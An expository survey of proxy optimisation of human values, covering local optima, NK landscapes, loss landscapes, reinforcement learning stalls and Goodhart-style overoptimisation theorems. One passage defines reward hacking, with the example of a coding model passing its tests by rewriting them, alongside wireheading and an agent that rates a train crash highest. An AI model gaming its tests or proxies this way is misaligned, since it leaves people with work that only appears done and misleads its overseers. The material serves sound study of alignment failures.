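# Proxy optimisation of human values and the problem of local optima

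## What a proxy is, and what it means for optimisation to stall

Proxy optimisation means improving a system against a measurable score that stands in for something people want but cannot measure directly. Nobody knows how to write human values down as a formula, so developers who want an AI system to behave well train it against a proxy, which may be a reward, a rating, or a model that predicts what people will approve of. Training makes small changes to the system and keeps those that raise the score, so it can stall at a behaviour whose score no small change can raise. Mathematicians call this a local optimum. The behaviour may be the best possible, or it may be much worse than others that training cannot reach through small improvements, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

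*True value* means how good an outcome is by the human values at stake, whether or not anyone can measure it. The *proxy* is the measurable score that training raises in its place. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists happiness, good judgement and autonomy among the values that are hard to define and measure. Clicks and watch time are easy to count, but they often leave out people's wellbeing or work against it. More ordinary tasks also use proxies. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier, which is meant to label pictures it has never seen but is trained to reduce its error on pictures already collected.

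### How training uses a proxy

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. The rule that maps situations to actions is the agent's *policy*. In current AI systems the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. The aim is to maximise the expected return, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and with γ at 0 only the immediate reward matters (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Policy gradient methods, a common family, run the policy and estimate which actions led to high returns. They then adjust the parameters to make those actions slightly more probable and repeat the process, which true value affects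 only through the reward.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its reward from people's judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. Next they collect human preferences, typically by asking people which of two answers is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. In the usual form, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward model's score. Finally, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to score higher. Developers usually subtract a *KL penalty* from the score, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally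 the one they started from.

That makes two layers of substitution. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, describes human judgements as noisy and partial evidence of what people want, and the reward model approximates those judgements. Some methods remove or replace one of these layers. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation, which trains on the preference pairs without a reward model, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles. RLHF is also only one part of what developers now do after the initial training on text. Lambert sets it beside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, where the noise is lower. Those checks are still proxies, since a program can pass its tests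 without being the program somebody wanted.

### Peaks, plateaus and basins

The vocabulary for stalling comes from the study of search. *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* (Ochoa, Tomassini and colleagues, 2008) defines a *landscape* as a set of options, a rule for which options are neighbours, and a score for each option, like a height. A *local optimum*, or *peak*, is an option that scores higher than all its neighbours. The *global optimum* has the highest score of any option. Neighbouring options with the same score form a *plateau*, where the score gives no direction to move. *NILS* (2012), a paper on factory scheduling, studies landscapes with many plateaus.

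*Local search* is any method that improves on the current option by small steps. Steepest hill climbing evaluates every neighbour of the current option, moves to the best one if it scores higher, and otherwise stops. Gradient ascent applies the same idea to continuous quantities by calculating the direction in which the score rises fastest and taking a short step that way. The *basin* of a peak is the set of starting points from which a given search ends at that peak.

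Which points are peaks depends on the neighbour rule. For strings of N binary digits, Ochoa and colleagues count two strings as neighbours if they differ in one digit, so each string has N neighbours. If the search can flip two digits at once, some peaks may stop being peaks, even though no score has changed. Sánchez-Díaz and Mengshoel (2025), in *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes*, therefore call the landscape algorithm-dependent. They trace the picture of peaks and valleys to a 1932 paper on evolution by the geneticist Sewall Wright.

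### Ten options in a row

Suppose ten options stand in a line, each a neighbour of the ones directly beside it, with these scores:

| Option | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 12 |
| True value | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 0 |

The search uses only the proxy row. From option 0, steepest hill climbing moves to 1 and then to 2, where it stops because option 2 has a proxy of 6 and both its neighbours score less. From option 3 it also moves to 2. From option 4 it moves to 5, the better neighbour, and then to 6, where it stops with a proxy and a true value of 8. From option 7 it moves to 8 and then 9, where the proxy is 12 and the true value is 0. So the basins are options 0 to 3, options 4 to 6, and options 7 to 9.

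If the starting point is random, climbing raises the average proxy score from 6.3 to 8.4 and lowers the average true value from 3.4 to 2.8. Two different failures cause the drop in true value. The search that ends at option 2 has stalled, because options 6 and 9 have higher proxy scores but the search cannot reach them. The search that ends at option 9 finds the best proxy score in the row, but the result is *overoptimisation*, which means raising the proxy past the point where true value starts to fall. More search might help with a stall, but it causes the harm in overoptimisation.

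Overshooting and getting stuck can also occur in the same run. Starting from option 0, the search overshoots a little before it stalls, because its last step raises the proxy from 4 to 6 but cuts true value from 3 to 1. Testing only for falling true value would reveal the overshoot but not the far better option four places to the right.

Option 6 has the highest true value in the row but is only a local optimum of the proxy. A search that stops there does so because it doesn't check beyond option 7. Suppose an engineer lets the search jump two places at a time to avoid stalls. The search still gets stuck at option 2, since nothing within two places of it scores above 6. But from option 6 it can now reach option 8, which has a proxy score of 9, and it then moves on to option 9. Jumps of three places do no better. Jumps of four take the search from option 2 to option 6, but it then moves straight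 to option 9. No jump length in this row gets the search from option 2 to option 6 and keeps it there. Escaping a local optimum of the proxy helps only if the proxy is still a fair guide to true value among the options the search reaches next.

Several related terms describe ways to reach a point like option 9, or a smaller peak with the same fault. *Reward hacking* is earning a high proxy score in a way that defeats the task's purpose, as when a coding model passes its tests by rewriting them. *Reward-seeking* is choosing behaviour based on beliefs about what the grader will reward, which may produce good or bad behaviour, depending on the grader. *Wireheading* is when a machine or person gets the signal that measures success without the thing it was meant to track.

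### States, policies and parameters

An "option" in AI training can be a state of the world, a policy, or a setting of the network's parameters. Each gives a different optimisation landscape, and a local optimum in one need not be a local optimum in another.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses two functions to give each state of the world a value to humans and a value to an agent. In its example, an agent controls two railway switches. Humans rate the state in which both trains go straight at 0.9, the two states in which one train turns at 0.7 and 0.4, and the state in which both turn and crash at 0. The agent rates the first three states the same way but the crash at 1.0. As the agent's optimising power grows, probability concentrates on the states it values most, wherever they are, so the junction tends towards a crash from any starting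 odds. This optimiser is not restricted to neighbouring states, so it cannot stall. In the ten-option row, it would end at option 9 from every start. The model therefore describes overoptimisation and is a useful contrast to training, which does move by steps.

Now suppose the choice is between policies, each of which assigns probabilities to the ten options. If a policy that always chooses option 2 moves 1% of its probability to option 9, the average proxy rises from 6 to 6.06, while average true value falls from 1 to 0.99. Because this small change improves the proxy, option 2 is not a local optimum among policies that can mix options freely. Bhandari and Russo (2019), in *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods*, prove more generally that in a problem with finitely many states and actions, if every probabilistic policy is available, any point where the policy gradient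 is zero is a global optimum. They assume exact gradients and a starting distribution that covers the important states. Real training estimates gradients from sampled behaviour, so a model that never tries option 9 gets no evidence about it.

The guarantee also fails when the set of available policies is too small. Bhandari and Russo give an example with two places, left and right. Staying left costs 1 per period, staying right costs nothing, and moving either way costs 2. The agent's only parameter is θ, the probability of choosing "right" in either place. Setting θ to 1 is optimal when future costs are weighted heavily enough. In the long run, the agent is on the left a fraction 1 − θ of the time. It stays left with frequency (1 − θ)², at a cost of 1, and crosses in each direction with frequency θ(1 − θ), at a cost of 2. The average cost per period is therefore 1 + 2θ − 3θ², which starts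 at 1, rises to 4/3 at θ = 1/3 and falls to 0 at θ = 1. A local search that starts below θ = 1/3 moves to θ = 0 and stays there, at a cost of 1 per period, because an agent that rarely chooses "right" usually moves straight back after crossing, at a cost of 2 each way.

If the agent has a separate parameter for each place, it can escape the local optimum, provided that training sometimes starts it on the right. It can first learn to stay on the right when it is already there, which then makes crossing from the left worthwhile. With a single parameter, it cannot learn to stay without also learning to cross. The restricted set of policies includes the best one, at θ = 1, but not the intermediate policy that leads to it.

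Seeing only part of the state can have a similar effect. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) studies agents that have this limitation and choose actions from their current observation alone. In a toy problem, 5 of 15 policy-gradient runs ended at an inferior local optimum. The paper notes that this optimum exists in the space of policies itself and is not caused by the parameterisation, so any simple local search could get stuck there.

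A search can also stall because of how a model's parameters determine its output. Agarwal, Bullins and Singh (2022), in *Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration*, take a model whose output is θ²x and ask it to produce 1 when x is 1. At θ = 0 the output is 0, and a slightly larger output would be better. But the gradient with respect to θ is exactly zero, so gradient ascent that starts there never moves. Strictly, this is a flat spot rather than a peak, since any small change to θ improves the score. A different formula gives a true peak. Suppose the output is θ³ − 3θ and the target is 3. At θ = −1 the output is 2, and a small change to θ in either direction lowers it, so the search stops, although a setting near θ = 2.1 hits the target. This peak exists only among settings of θ. Among outputs, 2 is not a peak, because an output of 2.1 is closer to 3.

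Agarwal and colleagues show that, for smoothly parameterised policies, the parameter gradient vanishes at any local optimum among policies, but a vanishing gradient does not guarantee a local optimum. *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021) reports earlier results showing that more parameters can help when policies turn scores into probabilities. With too few, the landscape can have inferior plateaus and, in the worst case, exponentially many local optima, while with a full set simple gradient descent reaches the global optimum.

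A chatbot that flatters its users might stop improving for any of three reasons. Perhaps no nearby behaviour earns more approval, in which case a larger network will not help and the developers need a different proxy or a wider search. Perhaps franker answers would earn more approval but no small change to the parameters produces them, in which case a different network or training method might help. Or perhaps the users have settled into habits, and any small departure from them is less pleasant. This third obstacle is in the users' habits rather than in the chatbot, and it can persist even with a flawless optimiser if the proxy covers only the near future.

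### Early statements of the worry

Hendrycks and colleagues described this last kind of trap in 2021. They argued that short-term and long-term wellbeing often conflict, so local search may be especially prone to "bad local optima" and may encourage the impulsive pursuit of pleasure. Optimising over longer periods would help, but developers would wait longer for each result and could test their systems less often. They made this argument in a few sentences of a broad research agenda, without an experiment to support it. It rests on a claim about human psychology, for which they cited the hedonistic paradox, the idea that people who pursue pleasure directly tend not to find it.

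In 2022, the philosopher LaCroix raised a similar worry about search. Choosing an objective function implicitly defines a landscape, and the objective may not reward the intermediate steps that lead to the goal. (In the ten-option row, the way from option 2 to option 6 passes through options that score 5 and 4.) He concluded that even when the objective is an accurate proxy, a sufficiently complex set of actions will contain local optima whose results may be "grossly misaligned" with what people wanted. His argument doesn't depend on any special fact about wellbeing, only on the set of actions being complex enough. But complexity alone doesn't guarantee bad local optima, since Bhandari and Russo prove that some problems of any finite size have none.

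## Why some landscapes have many peaks

Even a landscape with a billion options has a single peak if a search can improve each feature without regard to the others. Extra peaks appear when features interact, so that the same change helps or harms depending on the other features. The standard way to study this is the NK model, which Stuart Kauffman proposed in the late 1980s to describe evolution by small mutations.

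### The NK model

An option in the model is a string of N binary digits, one for each feature, and neighbours again differ in one digit. Each feature contributes to the score, and its contribution depends on its own state and on the states of K other features. Tomassini, Vérel and Ochoa (2012), in *Complex Networks Analysis of Combinatorial Spaces*, write the score of a string s as the average contribution:

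Φ(s) = (1/N) Σᵢ φᵢ(sᵢ, sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₖ)

Here φᵢ is the contribution of feature i, and sᵢ₁ to sᵢₖ are the states of the K features that affect it.

A bolt, a nut and a spanner can each be imperial (0) or metric (1). Suppose first that K = 0, so each part earns points on its own, perhaps for its price. The bolt contributes 2 if it is imperial and 5 if it is metric, the nut 7 or 1, and the spanner 3 or 6. The string 010, with only the nut metric, scores (2 + 1 + 3)/3 = 2. Making the bolt or the spanner metric always adds 1 to the score, and making the nut imperial always adds 2. Every climb therefore ends at 101, which scores 6, after at most three steps.

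Now suppose the parts have to fit each other, with K = 1. Each part's contribution depends on itself and one other part: the bolt is paired with the nut, the nut with the spanner, and the spanner with the bolt. A matching metric pair contributes 9, a matching imperial pair 6, and a mismatched pair 3. An all-imperial set scores 6. Changing any one part breaks two of the three matches, and the score falls to (3 + 6 + 3)/3 = 4.

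| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, K = 0 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Score, K = 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

The second landscape has two peaks, 000 and 111. Someone with an imperial set who replaces one part at a time must pass through scores of 4 and 5 to reach 9. Steepest hill climbing leads to each peak from four of the eight strings. From 100, for instance, it leads to 000, the best neighbour. But two of the three uphill moves from 100 lead towards 111, so a climber that started there and picked uphill moves at random would reach the better peak two times in three.

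Not every interaction between features creates several peaks. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, reports that there is only one peak if interactions change the size of a feature's benefit but never turn it into a cost. Several peaks require at least one pair of changes that each lower the score alone but raise it together. With an imperial spanner, the bolt and nut are such a pair. Changing both, from 110 to 000, raises the score from 5 to 6, but changing only one lowers it to 4. Even a pair like this doesn't guarantee a second peak, because changing a third feature may open a route on which every step raises the score. The model can't show whether human values interact in this way.

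Researchers usually set each contribution to a random number between 0 and 1. The correlation between the scores of neighbouring strings is then 1 − (K + 1)/N (Reia and Fontanari, 2016, *Effect of group organization on the performance of cooperative processes*). At K = N − 1 it is zero, since flipping any digit replaces every contribution. A string and its N neighbours then have unrelated scores, so the string has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being a peak. There are 2^N strings, so the expected number of peaks is 2^N/(N + 1), or about 93 for N = 10 and about 50,000 for N = 20. A string in the larger landscape is less likely to be a peak because it has more neighbours, but the number of strings grows much faster than that probability falls.

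Reia and Fontanari studied a landscape of intermediate ruggedness, with N = 16 and K = 5. It has 296 local maxima among its 65,536 strings, while a completely random landscape of that size would have about 3,900. The average string scores 0.60 of the global maximum and the average local maximum scores 0.81, so moving from an average string to an average local maximum gains about half of the available improvement.

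A climb from a random start probably does a little better than that. Tomassini and his co-authors mapped every basin in small NK landscapes, with 30 random examples for each setting, and found that higher peaks tend to have much wider basins. But the highest peak's basin shrinks quickly as K rises. *Local Optima Networks* (Ochoa, Verel and colleagues, 2014) notes that peaks also tend to cluster in NK landscapes and several practical problems. Finding one good peak therefore gives some clue to where the others are. In the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities, this pattern breaks down close to the best tours.

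### How long a climb can take

Computer scientists judge the difficulty of a problem by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size, N. A method runs in *polynomial time*, which counts as efficient, if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of N, such as N² or N³. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem. Kaznatcheev reports earlier proofs that finding the global optimum of an NK landscape is NP-hard when K is 2 or more.

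His own results are about the more modest aim of reaching any peak at all. He proves that some landscapes with K = 2 have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long, so the climb doubles in length with every few features added. Choosing more cleverly among the uphill moves can't help there. He also shows that finding a peak in NK landscapes with K = 2 is as hard as any problem in PLS, a class of local search problems whose steps are quick to compute. Unless every problem in PLS can be solved in polynomial time, no polynomial-time method of any kind can find a peak in all of these landscapes.

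Even a landscape with one peak can be slow to climb. Kaznatcheev describes single-peaked landscapes in which a climber that picks uphill moves at random needs, on average, a number of steps that grows faster than any power of N to reach the peak. Yet every starting point has an uphill path to the peak of fewer than N steps.

These worst cases don't show that such landscapes are common. Kaznatcheev studied worst cases because biologists had no good evidence about which landscapes are typical. But the cases do show that a score can almost stop rising before it reaches a peak.

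### When the score leads the wrong way

Even one peak can keep a search from reaching its goal if the score rises towards that peak and falls along the route to the goal. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls such problems deceptive and gives the example of a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart and loosens when they push them together.

Their main experiment used a simulated robot in two mazes. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the nearest obstacle and four that showed the direction of the goal, and a small neural network controlled its movements. An evolutionary algorithm bred the networks by random variation and selection, starting with simple ones and gradually adding neurons and connections. In the ordinary version, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal. Both mazes had dead ends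 that ran towards the goal, so a robot at the end of one scored well and had to give up some of that score to get out.

In the alternative version, *novelty search*, selection didn't depend on the goal, and a network scored higher if its robot finished somewhere new. The novelty score was ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), the average distance from the robot's final position x to the k nearest final positions μᵢ of other robots, including an archive of earlier ones. As a control, Lehman and Stanley ran the algorithm with random scores.

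| | Distance to goal | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average robots tested | 56,334 | 18,274 | |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze with two outer walls removed, runs solved | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random. The last row shows the limit of novelty search. With walls missing, a robot could always finish somewhere new by moving into the empty space outside, which gave the search no information about the maze.

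The definition of novelty matters too. When Lehman and Stanley treated all robots that finished equally far from the goal as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. A robot on the right route might not count as novel if another had already reached a dead end at the same distance from the goal. But a crude definition worked if it distinguished between distant places. When they divided the maze into a grid of 16 squares and treated all final positions in a square as the same, the search still found the goal, though it took about three times as long.

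Straight-line distance to the goal measures success accurately at the goal itself, where it is zero, but it is a bad guide wherever a wall blocks the way. Distance along the corridors would probably have worked much better, but the experimenters could not have calculated it without knowing the route that the robot was supposed to find. Anyone who tries to reward the intermediate steps towards a behaviour that nobody has seen yet faces the same difficulty.

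Lehman and Stanley concluded that the objective itself can be the problem. A reply, *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023), attributes more of the problem to adding all the rewards into one number. It splits the maze into regions and treats the reward earned in each as a separate objective, without changing the total. Its method, lexicase selection, chooses parents by considering the objectives one at a time in random order, so a robot that does unusually well in one region can become a parent despite a poor total. With 16 or 64 objectives, it outperformed MAP-Elites, a method designed to preserve different kinds of behaviour. The rewards can therefore contain enough information to find the goal even when their total is misleading.

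### Fewer traps than expected in large neural networks

Training a neural network on labelled examples means lowering its *loss*, a measure of its error, so here the search runs downhill and can get stuck in a poor local minimum. *Model Merging* (2026) recounts that researchers long believed deep networks had many such minima. In practice, ordinary gradient methods kept finding good solutions.

One explanation relies on the number of dimensions. At a local minimum, the loss doesn't fall in any direction. At a *saddle point*, the gradient is also zero, but the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, so it can still be reduced. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, only one zero-gradient point in 1,024 would be a minimum with ten parameters, and practically none would be with a million. Early work developed this argument more carefully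 by comparing networks to spin glasses, a kind of disordered magnet, and concluded that poor minima become exponentially rare as dimensions increase. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, caution that nobody has verified its assumptions, such as independence between variables, for practical networks. The fully random NK landscape shows why independence matters and why rare peaks can still be numerous. As N grows, its peaks become a smaller share of all strings, but their number increases rapidly.

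More direct evidence came in 2018, when Garipov and colleagues and, independently, Draxler and colleagues looked for paths through parameter space between pairs of separately trained image classifiers. A straight line usually crossed a region of high loss, but they found curved or bent paths along which the loss stayed low, a property called *mode connectivity*. Huang and Deng describe a proof that, in sufficiently wide networks with a common type of neuron, all the parameter settings below any given loss form one connected region, so a path can reach the best settings without the loss ever rising above its starting value.

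Until recently the experiments covered little beyond classifiers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, found low-loss paths between two image generators and between two small models that match pictures with captions. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, did the same for small GPT-2-type language models with about 30 million parameters. Even after they matched up the interchangeable parts of each pair of networks, the loss rose by 0.26 to 0.45, depending on the training text, at the worst point on a straight line between two models trained with AdamW, a standard training algorithm. Adding a single bend to the path cut the rise to 0.04 to 0.06.

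A low-loss path between two successful models doesn't rule out other models getting stuck, and small networks certainly can. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) simulated training a "student" network to imitate a "teacher" with 17 hidden units, using 10,000 random starts for each student size. The student reached the global minimum in 13% of runs with 17 units, 59% with 18, and 99.6% with 19. In the poor minima, some of the student's units point the opposite way from the teacher's, and the rest have adjusted to offset the error, so correcting only one unit increases the error. Each extra unit adds directions in which the search can move, and many of the old minima become unstable.

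Very flat regions are a different obstacle. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) found that small networks often end up in long channels where the loss falls extremely slowly. In these channels, the output weights of two neurons grow without limit in opposite directions while their input weights become the same. Unless inspected closely, a channel looks like a flat local minimum. The channels did little harm in the paper's experiments because their losses were similar to those at ordinary minima.

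Flatness can be a much more serious problem, as Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* for tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of model. They prove that from any setting that isn't already optimal, a path leads to a lower loss without ever going uphill. Yet these models can represent parity functions, which compute whether the number of 1s among certain inputs is odd or even, and gradient descent can't learn parity functions in general in a polynomial number of steps. The likely obstacle is a saddle point around the half-learned solution, where the surface gets exponentially flatter as the number of inputs grows. Training could stall there for an impractically long time, even though the landscape has no bad valleys.

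Models with equal loss can behave differently. Zhang and colleagues connected models trained with two different algorithms and tested the models along the path on a kind of text absent from their training. These models did better on the unfamiliar text than expected from the two endpoints, although their loss on familiar text was about the same or slightly worse. If loss is the proxy, a wide connected region of good scores can contain models that differ in true value.

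### Why reinforcement learning is a separate case

Most of this evidence concerns supervised learning, where each example comes with its correct answer. It is therefore relevant to some parts of RLHF, such as training the reward model to predict people's choices, but much less relevant to the stage where the language model learns from the rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares supervised learning and reinforcement learning on image labelling. In supervised learning, the image and its correct label determine the gradient. In the reinforcement learning version, the model picks a label at random according to its current probabilities and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the gradient depends on which label it picked and is noisier. With ten labels, the model soon picks the right one, but a language model that must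 write a long answer may never sample a good one, in which case a smooth loss surface does not help.

Extra parameters can help when a peak exists only because of how parameters determine behaviour, but they can't remove a peak that comes from how behaviour is scored. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, a robot in a dead end loses score as it backs out, and it would lose just as much with a network a thousand times larger.

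*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that the gradient almost vanishes when a policy gives nearly all its probability to one output, even a poor one. The landscape also becomes flat if the reward model gives similar scores to all the outputs the policy tends to produce. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, for policies trained on logs of past decisions, the number of local maxima can grow exponentially with the number of available actions.

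That is again a worst case, and some reward landscapes are easy. *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign* (2026) argues this for one family of tasks with checkable answers. By contrast, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) reports that policies in a simple navigation task stayed at inferior strategies for long periods and then switched abruptly to better ones. Anyone who had stopped training during one of those periods could easily have concluded that the policy would not improve further.

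## When raising the proxy score lowers the true value

Unlike a stalled search, which misses gains in the proxy, an overoptimised system has raised the proxy score so far that the true value falls. People often sum up this problem with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. The law doesn't specify when the harm begins, how bad it gets or which proxies are at risk. Researchers have now used mathematical models to answer those questions for some kinds of proxy, and experiments to trace how true value rises and then falls as optimisation continues.

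### Why omitted values fall to their minimum

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of attributes that people care about. True value, U, and a cost function, C, both rise with every attribute. Only states with C ≤ 0 are feasible, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer gives the system a proxy that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. The system then changes the world gradually, and its proxy score approaches the highest feasible value.

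Their example is a service that recommends videos or posts. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at 100 or less. True value is highest at 5 each, for a total of 20. Suppose that none of the four can fall below zero, and that the service starts with 2 each of revenue and engagement and 6 each of diversity and wellbeing, for a total of 16. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement, maximising it raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, so the total falls to about 14.1.

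The system can settle only where every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its minimum. Suppose it has settled in a state where diversity, an omitted attribute, is still above its minimum. Reducing diversity slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources, because a higher level of any attribute requires more resources. Using those resources to increase revenue would raise the proxy, so the original state was not the proxy's maximum. The same argument applies to every other omitted attribute.

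That outcome isn't always bad, since the floor might be acceptable or the attribute unimportant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For any level u, consider the set of states that the cost limit allows and that are worth at least u. If this set is *compact* for every u, meaning that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction, then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true value below u, however low u is, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy for which this result doesn't hold.

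The proof uses the same exchange of resources. Among the states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy score, because a continuous function always has a maximum on a compact set. Starting from that state, slightly reducing an omitted attribute and slightly increasing a measured one raises the proxy score further. The new state must be worth less than u, because it scores higher than every state worth u or more. A system that continues to the proxy's maximum also exceeds the highest score among states worth at least u, and every state it reaches above that score is worth less than u. The floor matters because the exchange is possible only if the omitted attribute can be reduced.

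Compactness is plausible when returns diminish. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the true value it adds per unit of resources used. They show that, under some technical assumptions, compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. Extra revenue then adds less and less true value, while the system keeps reducing diversity and wellbeing to get it.

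### How the floor and the starting point matter

The philosopher Neth examines the theorem with a smaller example in *Against Proxy Optimization*. True value is x + y, where x might be happiness and y beauty. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. If the proxy is x alone, its maximum is at about (4.25, 0), where true value is about 4.25. Maximising the proxy therefore lowers true value if the search starts at (3, 3), where true value is 6, but raises it slightly if the search starts at (2, 2), where true value is 4.

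The route from (3, 3) is informative too. If the search gives up y only when it has to, it passes through these states:

| x (the proxy) | 3 | 3.58 | 3.8 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 3 | 3 | 2.60 | 2 | 0.70 | 0 |
| True value | 6 | 6.58 | 6.40 | 6 | 4.90 | 4.25 |

At first the search uses spare resources, so true value rises with the proxy. Beyond x = 3.58, raising x lowers y at an increasing rate. The last 0.25 increase in x lowers y by 2. Someone who checked true value only at the start and at x = 4 would find no change, although most of the loss was still to come.

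Neth raises two objections to explaining such failures by compactness. His example satisfies the condition, yet the search from (2, 2) does no harm, because the floor on y stops the losses. Without a floor, x could keep rising towards 4.32 while y fell without limit. The theorem guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and in practice they may not be.

His other objection is that compactness rules out any measure of true value with a lower limit. If no outcome can be worth less than 0, for example, then every state within the cost limit is worth at least 0, and the set of those states is unbounded, so it isn't compact. Yet rescaling x + y to lie between 0 and 1 wouldn't change how the states rank, and the search would end in the same bad corner. The failure therefore can't depend on outcomes being able to get infinitely bad.

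He proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every state with the highest true value has at least one omitted feature above its floor. The proxy's maximum then can't be the best state, because it puts every omitted feature at its floor. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state that has this feature at its floor is worse than the present state. Optimising the proxy then gives a worse result than doing nothing. In the example, Minimal Balance holds. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2), because the best state with y at 0 is worth 4.25.

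These conditions also assume less about value, since neither depends on a numerical scale. Minimal Balance requires only that some states are best, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states. Neth illustrates them with a university department that maximises its publication count. The department might gain by publishing more papers that are slightly less significant, but if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make up for the loss.

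Neth calls a proxy *locally valid* if raising it also raises true value in some neighbourhood of the starting state. In his example, x is locally valid at (3, 3) for a search that doesn't waste y, and it stops being valid at about x = 3.58. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for a system that wastes nothing, a designer can build such a proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity. But the designer would have to know how much each attribute currently matters and notice when the system had left the region where the proxy works. Neth points out that people use proxies because they can't measure such things.

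### Proxies that leave nothing out

A proxy can also be wrong without omitting anything. Cross and colleagues ask how accurate a proxy has to be before developers can rule out catastrophe. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it brings expected true value down to the level of the worst state, whichever optimiser is used.

Their first theorem concerns a world with finitely many states, in which people and the agent rate each state from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. Training guarantees that the two sets of ratings differ in at most a fraction β of the states. If people rate no state at 1 and β allows even one error, the agent can agree with people about every state except the worst one, and rate that at 1. The railway junction has four states, so a β of 1/4 allows an agent that prefers the crash. With ten switches there would be 1,024 states, and an agent could match people's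 ratings in about 99.9% of them and still prefer the worst.

Perfect states, which people rate at 1, offer some protection against catastrophic proxies. If there are m perfect states and people use at least three different ratings, a catastrophic proxy must contain at least m + 1 errors. It must underrate every perfect state and overrate the worst state, because otherwise an optimiser could settle on a perfect state and do no harm.

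The second theorem concerns a continuous world, where states are points in a box with any number of dimensions. Training guarantees that, for a state drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the two ratings differ by more than α with a probability below β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass this test however small α and β are. They construct it from true value itself:

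1. They trim the extremes, raising ratings near 0 and lowering ratings near 1 by at most half of α.
2. At one of the worst states, they add a thin spike that rises to 1.
3. At another state, they add a thin spike that falls to 0, so that the proxy still covers the whole scale.
4. They make both spikes so thin that a random test state falls inside one with a probability below β.

The proxy is within the tolerance everywhere outside the spikes, but its only maximum is now at one of the worst states in the world.

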